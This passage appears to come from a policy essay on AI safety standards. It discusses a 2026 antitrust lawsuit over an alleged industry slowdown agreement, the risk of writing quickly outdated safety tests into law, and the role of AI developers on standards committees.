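Companies that agree on safety rules can also face antitrust claims. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety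 talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

The plaintiffs will have to show there was an agreement, and public statements by several executives may not be enough. Even so, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

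The antitrust risk depends heavily on what the companies agree to do. A promise to hold back new models looks more like competitors agreeing to restrict output than a shared testing method does, because it limits what they sell. A 2004 US law gives standards bodies some protection by having courts weigh the benefits of their work against any harm to competition, but it does not extend to the companies that take part. Developers therefore face less risk agreeing on tests in an open standards body than agreeing on release dates among themselves.

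This makes it hard for companies to agree on the most important rule, which is to withhold a model that fails. The chemical industry's association had a similar difficulty, and antitrust law was one reason it never expelled a member. If a legislature or regulator sets the rule, rivals don't have to agree on it.

### The case against early mandates

A legal requirement can also arrive too early. A European law drafted in 2014 might have locked phones into Micro-USB, and AI tests can go out of date much faster than plugs. In two years, every new model might fail a test that separates dangerous models from safe ones today, or developers might have learned to pass it without making their models safer. Changing a test written into statute requires new legislation, which companies that have already paid to comply may well oppose.

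Europe may already be rewarding the wrong kind of standard. The first AI standard to gain legal effect there covers quality management, the kind of requirement that did little for safety at chemical plants. It was probably among the easier standards to finish because it requires procedures rather than results.

Developers also know more about their models than anyone else does. Google's experiments on its own traffic produced the designs behind HTTP/2 and QUIC, and a committee without Google's engineers could hardly have matched those designs. A safety committee that shut out AI companies would write worse tests, particularly if many of its members were new to drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted companies to identify themselves and other interests to have a fairer share of the seats, but it did not ask for companies to be excluded.

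These objections apply most strongly to writing a particular test into law, and much less to duties to publish results, report incidents and give outsiders access. Those duties remain useful when the tests change. Legislators can also leave the details to a document that is easier to amend, as they did with the charger directive. SB 53 goes further by letting developers choose their own tests and thresholds. That avoids fixing a bad test in law, but two developers can both comply and publish results that nobody can compare.
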